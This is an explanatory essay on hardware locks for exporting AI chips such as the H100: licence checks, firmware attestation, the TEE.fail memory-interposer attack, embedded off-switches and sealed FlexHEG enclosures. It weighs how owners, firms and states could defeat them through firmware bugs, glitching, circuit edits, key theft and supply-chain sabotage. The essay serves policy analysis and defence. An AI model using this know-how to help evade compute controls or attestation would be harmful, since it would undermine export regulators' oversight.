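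Petrie suggests that several regulators should sign each licence, but that would not stop a thief with Nvidia's firmware key, who could sign firmware that runs without a licence. Firmware would need the same protection, with more than one person or organisation approving every release. That would also make it harder for a single employee to add a back door, although the reviewers could all miss a well-hidden one.

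Nvidia could revoke a stolen key, and the H100 has a feature for this. But the chip has to receive the revocation first, most likely through a firmware update. A chip that never gets the update will keep accepting firmware signed with the stolen key.

### Updates that the owner does not want

Supporters of firmware controls can reply that chipmakers routinely fix flaws. A signed update corrects the flaw, rollback protection prevents a return to the old version, and attestation confirms both. AMD's response roughly followed this pattern. A customer who rents a protected machine can check its attestation report to confirm that the fix is installed.

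This works well when the person who controls the machine wants the correction, though it can still be slow. AMD gave its customers a first fix in December 2024, but its target dates for some products were in April and May 2025, more than six months after Google's report. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), guidance from the maker of a widely used version of Linux, says a complete fix has to come from the manufacturer of each computer. Machines without that fix remain vulnerable even if their operating system is updated.

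An owner who benefits from the flaw has a reason not to install the fix. In *The Angry Path to Zen*, a talk at a hacker congress, Kollenda described how his team still loads its own microcode onto AMD processors by using unpatched machines. His purpose is research, but a smuggler could also leave chips unpatched. When NiceHash unlocked the mining cards, Tom's Hardware observed that owners could keep their current drivers if Nvidia released a stricter one.

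Rollback protection doesn't block a faulty release that is newer than the chip's last update. Suppose the H100 in Kuala Lumpur has its counter at 8. Nvidia releases version 9, which contains a bug that disables the lock, and then version 10 to fix it. The counter blocks everything below 8, so the company can still install version 9. Only installing version 10 and raising the counter would prevent this, and the company decides whether to do so. Petrie warns that companies could exploit a faulty release indefinitely on chips last updated before it came out.

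A regulator could press owners to update by refusing new licences to any chip that does not attest that it runs version 10. With week-long licences, a company that still depended on them would have to update within about a week of running time. A company that had already used the bug would no longer need licences, but the regulator would see that the chip had stopped requesting them. That might justify an inspection if the company could not show that the chip had failed or gone out of service.

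Nvidia could also make each firmware version expire. The driver released by accident in March 2021 would have done much less damage if it had stopped working after a month. An expiry date would not help against a bug that gives the owner full control of the firmware, because the owner could disable the expiry too. Compliant data centres would also risk a shutdown whenever an update arrived late.

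Manufacturers can at least close the hole in new chips before they leave the factory. Nvidia did something similar with its mining limiter. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the wider limit applied only to newly made cards. A firmware lock could likewise improve with each new batch of chips, but owners of earlier batches could still use any holes they had found.

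### The comparison with copy protection

Critics liken these controls to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that film and game publishers use to stop customers from copying what they buy. Rohlf considers the two very similar in design and enforcement, and Smith also described the mining limiter in terms of DRM. In both cases, the seller hands a locked device to the person the lock is meant to restrain, and that person needs to find only one mistake to defeat it. Rohlf concludes that a control on AI chips would have to be almost perfect to have lasting value.

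The fact that chips can't be copied gives a firmware-only lock less protection than it first appears to, because a smuggler can still copy the bypass. Chips do differ from films in this respect. Once a pirate has extracted a film, it plays on any device, whereas a smuggler who unlocks one H100 has one working H100 and still has to buy, power and cool every other chip. But Rohlf's own test is that the cost of an attack should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips, and a lock with a bug in firmware that every chip shares would fail it.

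Supporters also have a good counterexample in the iPhone. The CNAS report on governable chips points out that the Secure Enclave, the part of an iPhone that guards its keys, has largely withstood attack in recent years. Rohlf acknowledges this but replies that a country trying to escape export controls would invest far more than anyone spends on unlocking phones. The iPhone is still the best evidence that a company can build a strong lock into a product and sell it in huge numbers. But most iPhone owners want the lock to work and are glad to install an update that repairs it, an advantage Nvidia would lack.

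## Can someone who holds the chip break it physically?

Even firmware without bugs runs on circuits that the chip's owner can measure, disturb and cut. Nvidia says in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them. The evidence on physical attacks therefore also comes from related hardware, mainly the server processors that work beside AI chips and the graphics cards that Chinese workshops take apart and rebuild.

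### What an attacker can do to the hardware

The cheapest attacks tap the wires between components. An attacker fits a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a processor and its memory and records the traffic to learn data or keys. Engineers use similar equipment for debugging, so it is easy to buy. An interposer only captures data that leaves the chip's package, the sealed casing around the silicon. The H100's own memory is inside the package, and Gu and colleagues warn that opening the package is likely to damage the silicon permanently. Tapping the wires would also do little against the lock described earlier, because a licence isn't secret and works only once, on one chip.

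Glitching means causing an error in the chip at a useful moment by disturbing its supply voltage or hitting it with a laser pulse. The target could be the check on a licence's signature, or the counter that holds the remaining allowance. Ansari thinks a well-funded private group could attempt voltage glitching with equipment already on the market. But glitches often fail, and a designer can add circuits that detect them and cancel the allowance. If a glitch only gets one false licence accepted, the attacker has to succeed again when that licence runs out.

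Other attacks read secrets from outside the chip. Its power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is processing, and enough measurements can reveal a key. Ansari puts the tools for this in the same commercially available class. These attacks pose little threat to a lock that uses public keys because, as Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the chip stores only the regulator's public key. Attestation is more vulnerable because the chip signs its reports with a private key. Someone who extracted that key could forge clean reports from the chip, whatever firmware it was running. Nvidia gives every H100 a different key, so each theft would compromise only one chip.

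The most powerful attacks change the circuit itself. An attacker could use a focused ion beam, a laboratory machine that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale, to bypass the part of the chip that enforces the lock. According to Petrie, the features of the newest chips are too small for the most common ion-beam tools. Ansari expects that only states with specialised laboratories could make such edits, and thinks editing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for them.

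Petrie's design with thousands of small locks is meant to make both glitching and editing impractical. An attacker would have to defeat most of the locks on every chip without damaging the working circuits next to them. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per lock leaves enough room for the defences that payment cards need against glitching and power measurement. The chip may have room for larger locks, though. Ten thousand locks of the current size would fill about 0.5% of an H100, so locks four times as large would fill only 2%. A flaw shared by all the locks would be a bigger problem, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs on each chip.

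### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called van Schaik showed that they could tap a server's wires and record its memory traffic for under $1,000, using second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. Their paper, *TEE.fail*, argues that a hobbyist could do the same. Its name refers to trusted execution environments (TEEs), the sealed areas that processors and AI chips offer.

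Two attacks published a month earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, used interposers to break the sealed areas of Intel and AMD processors. Both worked only with DDR4, an older type of server memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the type in newer servers, allowing it to target the processors that Nvidia's protection relies on.

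All three attacks exploit the way Intel and AMD server processors encrypt memory, which always turns the same data, at the same place in memory, into the same scrambled result. Suppose an attacker sees the wires carry 7F3A when the processor stores the word "yes". If 7F3A later appears for the same place in memory, the attacker knows that the word is "yes" without breaking the encryption. The team used such matches to work out secret keys while a processor was signing with them. Nvidia avoids the problem on the link between the H100 and the main processor by mixing a number that changes with every message into the encryption.

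The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which an owner already has. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that the attack takes three minutes. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts it at about 15 minutes. Either would be short enough for an owner to attack a room full of servers.

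| Protection | Hardware attacked | What the team obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | Fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors | The key behind a machine's attestation reports |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Zen 5 EPYC processors | Signing keys from software inside a protected area |
| Nvidia Confidential Computing | No Nvidia chip | A valid report from a chip in another computer, which the team presented as its own |

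The Intel result was the most serious. Each Intel server has a key, certified by Intel, that is used to approve the machine's other attestation keys. The team extracted this key from a server that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With it, they could approve their own attestation keys and sign any report they liked, on any computer. Intel's *TEE.fail* advisory (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the newer Xeon 6 as affected.

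The forged Intel reports also undermined Nvidia's attestation. An H100 can run in its sealed mode only with a protected area on the main processor, so a careful customer checks two reports, one from the chip and one from the processor. Goodin explains that Nvidia's report does not identify which protected area the chip is serving. The team therefore paired a forged processor report with a genuine one from an Nvidia chip in a different computer. Both checks passed while the customer's job ran with no protection. The researchers said they did not need to own an Nvidia chip.

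### What this means for a licence lock

TEE.fail extracted keys from an Intel processor and from software on an AMD one, but it did not break the H100 or obtain the chip's own identity key. The attack also defeats only a proof about a machine, while a licence lock stops the chip from working. If the H100 in Kuala Lumpur had used up its last licence, it would stay halted even if the company could sign false reports.

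How much the attack harms attestation depends on what the regulator asks. If the regulator asks whether one particular H100 has installed version 8 of its firmware, TEE.fail gives no way to fake the answer, because the reply has to carry that chip's own signature and a borrowed report would carry another chip's. But if the regulator asks whether a company trained a model inside the sealed area, or whether a meter running on the main processor counted all of the work, the company could show a clean report from one machine and do the work on another. Stolen keys could also help to fake a location if the main processor signs the location replies.

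Nvidia could presumably stop the borrowing by tying each report to one protected area, but that would achieve little while owners can forge the main processor's report. Some owners may be able to do this with software alone. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack that forged AMD's attestation reports this way and worked every time.

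### What the chip makers promise

Intel replied that it still considered physical attacks like TEE.fail "out of scope", meaning that it had never promised its product would resist them. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix. Intel also told the researchers that no update could repair the memory encryption in processors it had already made. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fuller protection would significantly raise the cost of owning a server.

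AMD sometimes fixes flaws that fall outside its security promise, but a regulator could not rely on it to do so. In December 2025 it released firmware updates against a physical attack that it described as outside that promise in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. It planned no mitigation for another attack outside the promise, which required access to the motherboard, according to AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

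Nvidia told Goodin that physical security at the site, together with protections such as Intel's, reduces the risk. Goodin writes that all three companies exclude physical attacks from their protections, but Nvidia excludes only sophisticated ones. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives an interposer on the memory or on the link to the main processor as an example of the basic attacks that Nvidia's protection should stop. TEE.fail used an interposer on the server's memory, which Nvidia's paper leaves to Intel and AMD to protect. Neither company promises to protect it against this attack, so a customer who read only Nvidia's paper could easily have expected more protection than they had.

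### Built for tenants, used against owners

Cloud security relies on the company running the server to guard the building. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes a cloud provider running the chip, a chip maker securing it, and a customer controlling the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that chip makers gave up resistance to physical attack to keep their security features fast, which leaves the cloud provider to secure the hardware. A licence lock, however, may be meant to restrain the cloud provider itself.

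The original version of Intel's SGX was closer to what a licence lock needs. According to Goodin, Intel first put SGX into personal computers, partly to stop their owners from copying films. That version protected at most 256 megabytes of memory, little enough for Intel to use stronger encryption, which makes the same data look different each time it is encrypted. Servers have to protect terabytes, and the stronger method would have slowed them too much. A licence lock has only a few numbers to protect, so its designer could use the stronger method or keep the numbers inside the chip.

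Some blockchain services have already relied on this technology to guard against untrusted owners, letting strangers join with their own servers if the attestation reports are clean. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator on one such service, BuilderNet, could exploit other people's confidential transactions for profit without being detected. Another service, Secret Network, shared one master key among its servers, so a single compromised server could expose everyone's data.

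Secret Network responded by admitting only servers it knew. The researchers describe similar remedies, such as checking that a server is in a secure cloud facility or keeping a list of processors known to be in safe places. A blockchain service can refuse unknown servers, but these remedies would help an export regulator much less, because a regulator that already knew every chip was in trustworthy hands would have little need for hardware controls.

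The H100's security features also "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", according to RAND, as quoted by Ansari. O'Gara and colleagues want any control on AI chips to have unusually reliable tamper protection, with routine audits against standards modelled on those the US government applies to encryption hardware. The enclosure that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed would go further. It would erase its secrets if it detected an intrusion and could permanently disable the chip by blowing fuses. They expect reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years.

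### Rebuilt graphics cards

Chinese workshops already modify large numbers of Nvidia gaming cards, though not to defeat a lock. They rebuild the cards for AI work, which often needs more memory than games do. Niederste-Berg reported in *Modding der GeForce RTX 4080* in August 2026 that many RTX 4080 cards were on sale in China with 32 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount.

A leaked video that emerged in October reportedly shows workshops removing the processors and memory from RTX 5090 cards and soldering them onto boards designed for servers. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026), which summarises a Tom's Hardware article, gives an estimate of thousands of cards a day but cautions that it rests on the leaked footage. Even at a tenth of that rate, this soldering would be routine factory work.

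Some of the products on sale are doubtful. In September an RTX 5090 with 96 gigabytes of memory, three times the normal amount, appeared on Alibaba for under $4,000. That was about 65% of the price of an unmodified card, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba*. A card with triple the memory would normally cost more, and Gerke also questioned the price and specifications in *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht*.

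Another 96-gigabyte card appeared in November, inside a computer offered only to businesses. HardverFokusz.hu's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026) lists 16 memory modules of 3 gigabytes each, which add up to 48 gigabytes. Either the card has another 16 modules or it has half the advertised memory. The site also repeats a claim that the card is based on an RTX Pro 6000, a professional model that comes with 96 gigabytes from the factory.

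These reports are about gaming cards, and none describes a board altered to get around a security check. The memory upgrades would not work on an H100 because its memory is inside the package. Moving a complete H100 package to another board would be closer to what the workshops already do.

Moving a chip to a new board threatens some controls much more than others, because it does not change the circuits inside the chip. If a control depended on a separate component on the board, a workshop could try to replace that component or leave it behind. Nvidia's Ampere chips, the generation before the H100's, used a separate microcontroller to check whether their firmware was still valid, according to Nertney. The H100 has its root of trust on the chip, so the start-up check and the identity key would move to the new board with it. A regulator could lose track of chips if it relied on the labels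 on their boards, but it could still recognise a chip by its identity key if the chip responded to a query.

### Sabotage before the chip ships

The physical attacks above all start with a finished chip, and most must be repeated on each new chip. An insider at the designer or the factory could instead weaken the control before production. Ansari considers this the most serious threat from a state, because one hidden change could affect an entire production run. The lock would appear to work on every chip until someone used the hidden way around it.

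An outsider might also sabotage the owners by using a back door to shut down chips that have valid licences. Petrie lists preventing this among the aims of his design. Because of this risk, a country importing the chips would have its own reasons to want them inspected.

Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and imaging their circuits. The size of the sample depends on how many chips the saboteur changed. If a fraction *f* of the chips is altered and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance that they pick no altered chip is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Suppose a run of 100,000 chips contains 1,000 altered ones, or 1%. A sample of 299 then has a 95% chance of including at least one:

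1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95

If only 100 chips are altered, the inspectors need to sample about 3,000. Taking a chip apart destroys it, so the inspection would destroy 3% of the run.

If a saboteur alters the whole production run, any chip the inspectors pick will contain the change, but they still have to recognise it. A back door might involve a tiny share of the H100's 80 billion transistors, and it is unclear how reliably imaging would find it. Inspecting more chips won't help if imaging can't detect that kind of change. The inspectors also need a trustworthy copy of the design for comparison. If the saboteur altered the design itself, the chip would match it, so the design audit has to come first.

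Imaging would miss sabotage that doesn't change the circuits. An insider who kept copies of the chips' private identity keys, which Nvidia is supposed to destroy, could forge attestation reports for every chip in the run. To prevent that, inspectors would have to watch the factory create and load the keys, or each chip would have to generate its own key and never release it.

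## Would breaking one chip unlock thousands?

Breaking one chip could unlock thousands if it gives the attacker a program, a flaw or a stolen key, because these work on every chip of the same type and can be copied at almost no cost. Security engineers call this a **class break**. Nvidia's mining cards were unlocked this way, with software that NiceHash wrote once and owners downloaded. By contrast, someone who cuts a circuit inside an H100 with an ion beam unlocks only that chip and must start again on the next.

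### The cost of the next chip

A simple formula captures the difference. Let *F* be the cost of the first break, including specialists, equipment and ruined chips. Let *c* be the cost of unlocking each chip after that, and *n* the number of chips. The attacker pays

*F* + *n* × *c*

and gains *n* × *v*, where *v* is how much more a working chip is worth to the attacker than a locked one. If *c* is smaller than *v*, the attack pays for itself once *n* exceeds *F* ÷ (*v* − *c*). If *c* is larger than *v*, it never does.

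The figures below are invented for illustration and set *v* at $25,000.

| Attack | *F* | *c* | Average cost for 100 chips | Average cost for 10,000 chips | Pays for itself above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in shared firmware | $20 million | $50 | $200,050 | $2,050 | About 800 chips |
| Small device fitted to each board | $2 million | $5,000 | $25,000 | $5,200 | 100 chips |
| Circuit edit on each chip | $5 million | $40,000 | $90,000 | $40,500 | Never |

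Exploiting the firmware flaw is the worst value for a smuggler with 100 chips and the best for one with 10,000. A lock that is expensive to break only the first time therefore deters small smugglers but not large ones, who are the main concern of export controls. To deter large smugglers, a lock must be expensive to break on every chip.

The middle row is there because a physical attack can be cheap to repeat. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common physical attack on secure boot: the attacker swaps the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as the chip checks the signature. Finding the right moment might take a laboratory months, but if someone then built the timing into a small circuit board, a technician could presumably fit one to each machine. Others can also copy a published method, such as the TEE.fail team's,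 without paying for the research.

A chip's value is harder to estimate than its price. A buyer barred by export rules may value a working chip well above what an ordinary customer pays. But no attacker should spend more on unlocking a chip than the same computing power costs by another route, such as renting chips abroad or smuggling older ones that have no lock. As those older chips wear out, *v* would rise, and so would the amount worth spending to break the lock.

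Time matters as well as money. Suppose, again for illustration, that a laboratory attack takes eight hours of machine time per chip. Attacking 10,000 chips would take 80,000 hours, or about nine years on one machine running day and night. If exploiting a firmware flaw took five minutes per chip, one technician working around the clock on one chip at a time would need about 35 days. A script that updated whole racks together would take much less time. Laboratory attacks also sometimes fail. If one attempt in five destroys the chip, the attacker needs 12,500 locked chips to get 10,000 working ones.

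### Who is attacking?

Ansari sorts attackers into three groups by their resources. CNAS's three settings, by contrast, depend mostly on how much an attacker fears being caught.

**Commercial firms** want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. Ansari expects them to look for weak start-up checks or mistakes in the licence test, or to rearrange their work so that it looks harmless. He thinks existing techniques can in principle stop these attacks. Petrie and Aarne add that a company would fear whistleblowers and would probably involve only a few trusted employees. But they also note that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the technical changes that let its cars cheat on emissions tests.

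**Well-resourced private groups** in countries that tolerate them could attack chips using glitching and power measurement. Ansari expects such attacks to be "selective rather than industrial". Petrie designs mainly against such an attacker, a secret project with $1 billion that aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget allows up to $100,000 per chip, probably more than a chip would be worth to any commercial buyer.

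**States** have the laboratories for circuit editing, but Ansari thinks even they could not edit thousands of chips economically. He makes an exception for sabotage in the supply chain.

The claim that states cannot scale physical attacks is sound if each chip takes weeks of expert work, but much weaker if each takes eight hours, because a government can buy more machines. Twenty machines could unlock 10,000 chips in under six months. An attacker might also need fewer chips. Petrie and Aarne report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. Twenty machines could unlock that many in about five weeks. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take them more than four and a half years, and the chips would be well out of date by then.

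Petrie and Aarne are less confident than Ansari that physical attacks will stay small. They imagine a state that openly breaks an agreement, assigns thousands of experts to find flaws, and develops a routine process for disabling the controls. They write that whether this works depends on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and money each chip takes. Nobody can measure those quantities yet, because no AI chip with such controls exists.

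Ansari's exception is also too narrow. A state can study a handful of chips in its laboratory to look for a weakness that all the chips share, such as a firmware bug or a common secret, and then it doesn't have to repeat the laboratory work on each chip. The AMD flaw, which involved a shared key, was of this kind. The laboratory work becomes part of *F*, and *c* falls to the cost of a software update. Designers can defend against shared keys by giving every chip different secrets, but this doesn't protect against shared bugs.

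Supply-chain sabotage costs the least per chip, but a country without advanced chip plants would need an insider at a company such as Nvidia or TSMC. Sabotage is easier for a country that helps design the control. Petrie and Aarne warn that such a country could steer the design towards a subtle weakness, for example an enclosure that a particular kind of laser can defeat.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

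Petrie's embedded off-switch, the design with thousands of small locks, is meant to make the cost of unlocking each chip enormous. The firmware lock tests a licence in one place, whereas each of these locks, which Petrie calls security blocks, runs its own test and controls one simple function. One might control a switch that sends data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1, and another might control a circuit that adds numbers.

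The blocks all follow the same cycle, independently of one another:

1. The chip powers on, and the block's allowance starts at zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number.
3. An ordinary controller on the chip collects the numbers from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the regulator.
4. The regulator signs a licence for each number and sends the licences back.
5. The block checks that its licence contains the number it generated and that the signature fits the regulator's public key. If so, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
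6. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops the function it controls.

The allowance starts at zero because a regulator has no reliable way to send a shut-off signal to a smuggled chip in an unknown, shielded building. To shut a chip off, the regulator only has to stop replying. The controller that carries the messages need not be secure because it cannot forge a signature. Altered firmware could lose or delay the licences, but that would only leave the chip locked.

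The public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can rewrite it. The random numbers are long enough that repeats are not a practical concern. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips, and two licences per block per day for five years, the regulator would issue about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a new number matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

These blocks are small. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random-number generator can take as few as 70 transistors. Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000:

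10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5% of an H100

Renewing the licences may be a bigger problem than the space. Ten thousand numbers of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes per chip at each renewal. Petrie's figure is about 10 kilobytes, which fits a design with fewer than a thousand blocks. He concedes that even this could worry the operators of an isolated data centre, because someone might hide stolen data in the outgoing messages. For 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, two renewals a day would require the regulator to sign about 23,000 licences every second. Computers can do that only if signing is automatic, which has the weakness described earlier.

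To estimate how much work the redundancy adds, suppose an ion-beam machine needs ten minutes to disable one block and the attacker must disable just over half of 10,000 blocks. One chip would take about 35 days, and 10,000 chips would take about 950 machine-years, compared with nine in the earlier example. The real number of edits is uncertain and depends on how well software can avoid the parts of the chip that are still locked. Petrie writes in one place that the attacker must defeat every block and in another that a majority would be enough.

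Ansari's objection that 40,000 transistors leaves little room applies most strongly to circuits that detect glitches. The other additions he has in mind, calculations that always take the same time and random masking of the numbers, protect secrets that these blocks do not hold. A designer who needed more room could use fewer, larger blocks. For example, 2,000 blocks of 200,000 transistors would fill the same 0.5% of the chip, but an attacker would have only a fifth as many blocks to defeat.

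### Attacks that open every block

Petrie lists the attacks he expects and a defence against each. The last column below adds whether one success would spread.

| Attack | Petrie's main defences | Would it open other chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing an old licence | A new random number each time | Yes, if the attacker finds a general way to make the numbers repeat |
| Running software that avoids the locked parts | An audit to confirm that several blocks control every path | Yes, because anyone can copy the software |
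| Glitching | Thousands of separate targets, checks at random times, glitch detectors | Not directly, but a device that automated it could spread |
| Editing circuits | Tiny features, lock circuits beside working ones, duplicate counters | No |
| Extracting secrets | No secrets in the main design, different secrets elsewhere | Only if chips share a secret |
| Adding a back door before production | Design audits, imaging of sample chips | Yes, across the production run |
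| Breaking the cryptography | Several algorithms, some of them resistant to quantum computers | Yes |
| Stealing the regulator's key | Several signatories, secure key storage, different keys for different batches | Yes, on every chip that accepts the key |

Extra blocks help most against glitching and circuit editing. They don't protect against a stolen key, or against a flaw in the signature check that every block shares.

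Petrie proposes putting several different designs on each chip to guard against a shared flaw. If each of four designs were used in a quarter of the blocks, an attacker who broke one design would still find three-quarters of the blocks locked. Fully unlocking the first chip would then take roughly four times as much effort. That advantage depends on the designs failing for different reasons, which is less likely if the same engineers produce all four.

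He sketches three alternatives. One replaces the random-number generator with a permanent counter, because outsiders can't easily verify that a generator is truly random. With daily licences, the counter needs about 2,000 one-way fuses per block for five years of use. Another replaces the public-key signature with a secret key that the block shares with the regulator, as a precaution against quantum computers that might one day forge signatures. This again gives the block a secret that an attacker could extract, so every block would need its own key.

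The third alternative uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives the regulator a copy. For each licence, the block requests 50 of those bits, chosen at random. An attacker who eavesdropped on 100 licences could have seen up to 5,000 bits, or half the secret, and would typically have to guess the other 25 bits in a new request. Petrie estimates that this would take 2²⁵ guesses, or about a year at one per second. That estimate is probably too high. Some requests would contain fewer unknown bits, and if the block makes a new request after each guess, the average falls to (4/3)⁵⁰, or about 1.8 million guesses, which would take three weeks at the same rate. This would still slow an attack on a five-year-old chip, but not by much if the attacker can work on all the blocks at once.

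A stolen key remains the most serious danger. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so with 20 batches, one stolen key would unlock about 5% of the chips. But he also wants the public key built into the circuit, so the factory would presumably have to change part of its printing pattern for every batch. A permanent public key also leaves the regulator no easy way to recover from a theft.

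If someone destroyed every copy of the regulator's key, all the chips would instead stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places, and issuing licences that last for days so that a network failure does not stop honest users' chips.

### A guard beside the chip

The main alternative to scattered locks is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that seals an AI chip, its memory and a separate "guarantee processor" in one enclosure. Every instruction and piece of data going into or out of the chip passes through the guarantee processor. It can sign statements about the chip's work, encrypt data so that only approved chips can read it, or block a job that breaks a rule.

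This makes it far more capable than an off-switch. It could count the operations used to train a model across many chips. Petrie and Aarne explain that adding the chips' totals together could count some operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would report 5,000 instead of 3,000. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip that contributed and updates an entry only when it receives a higher number. For a million chips, the list would be about 30 megabytes.

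The guarantee processor could also stop the chip if the owner failed to install an update within, say, three months. That would discourage owners from leaving a flaw they could exploit unpatched, though an owner who already had full control of the guarantee processor could ignore the deadline.

If the guarantee processor is a separate part, someone could also divert AI chips from the supply chain before the factory adds it, and each chip would then work without restriction at no extra cost. The 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues suggests pairing each chip cryptographically with a particular processor, so that the chip will not run without that processor. Petrie's security blocks avoid the problem because the factory makes them as part of the AI chip.

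### One wall to breach

FlexHEG's physical security depends on the enclosure. Its walls contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change if anyone cuts it, and other sensors watch for lasers, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. Any sign of intrusion triggers the key erasure and fuse-blowing described earlier.

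Companies already sell small devices with this kind of protection. Petrie and Aarne count four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM model. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that states probably could, but that the cost per device was difficult to estimate. Without that estimate, nobody can say whether a state could unlock thousands of enclosed chips or only a few.

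AI chips are also much harder to enclose than cryptographic devices because they produce so much heat. Petrie and colleagues calculated that a solid copper wall 2 centimetres thick, pressed against a 700-watt chip, would be 42°C hotter on the inside than on the outside. Nvidia's newer B200 produces up to 1,200 watts. Air or liquid could carry the heat out, but the wall would then need openings that tools cannot get through.

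A larger enclosure would be easier to build, and a manufacturer could seal a whole rack, but an attacker could then spread the cost of one breach across all the chips inside. If a breach costs $100,000 and each enclosure holds one chip, the attacker pays four times the value assumed earlier for each chip. With 72 chips in a sealed rack, the attacker pays about $1,400 per chip.

Sealed racks would also be difficult to repair. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Operators would have to either open enclosures regularly, which would let an attacker disguise tampering as repair, or install spare chips and leave the broken ones inside.

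With one cheaper design, a single leak could defeat the protection on every chip that uses it. The chip's enclosure would generate a key from its own physical properties, and the chip would need that key to decrypt its firmware. Any damage to the enclosure would destroy the key. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained the decrypted firmware once could run every damaged device, and that one dishonest employee could leak it.

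The effect on performance is also uncertain. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between H100s would use about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11%. These are rough calculations based on 75 operations per byte, not measurements. Petrie and Aarne suggest that buyers might tolerate an overhead of 1–2% ordinarily and 5% if regulations required it, so encrypting the links might be acceptable under a mandate, but encrypting the memory probably would not. Dedicated circuits could reduce the overhead. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 AI chips and 36 main processors. This suggests that the encryption is practical, but it doesn't show how much overhead a guarantee processor that inspects the traffic would add.

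### Prototypes and timetables

Developers have tested parts of these designs, but Ansari classifies FlexHEG, like the off-switch, as still needing research. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described work on a FlexHEG demonstration unit built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend the unit to meet their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that monitors a chip's power use. Power use is hard to falsify without altering the hardware, but it gives only indirect evidence of what the chip is computing.

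The most concrete test of a tamper response used explosives. The BSides Las Vegas talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reported eight trials with small charges on the P100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. Four destroyed the chip. In the others, the chip came loose, stayed intact or showed no clear damage, depending on the arrangement. The trials did not include sensors to detect an intrusion, and the speaker had not yet solved safe handling, permits and transport. Data-centre operators seem unlikely to accept explosives in their racks when erasing keys or blowing fuses might be enough.

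Independent attacks on a complete system would be more informative. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes Lucid Computing's plan to fit verification equipment to two servers with eight H100s each. An outside team would choose its attacks without showing Lucid the plan, and the results would become public even if the system failed. Sixteen chips are enough to find a flaw and measure how long each break takes, which would give the first real estimates of *F* and *c*.

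Other researchers prefer not to depend on a sealed chip. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes equipment that data centres could add to existing hardware, with guards and inspections to ensure correct installation. The system does not rely on seals or hardware keys alone, so extracting one key should not defeat it. Researchers still need to critique the design on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) would also collect evidence of how a cluster uses its computing power, but it does not address undeclared chips. Neither approach would disable a chip that smugglers had already taken elsewhere.

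Petrie and Aarne estimate that a project costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working FlexHEG system. Operators could deploy it in two to four years if it can easily be added to existing hardware through a firmware update or extra components. Seals and cameras that reveal tampering might be ready in one to three years.

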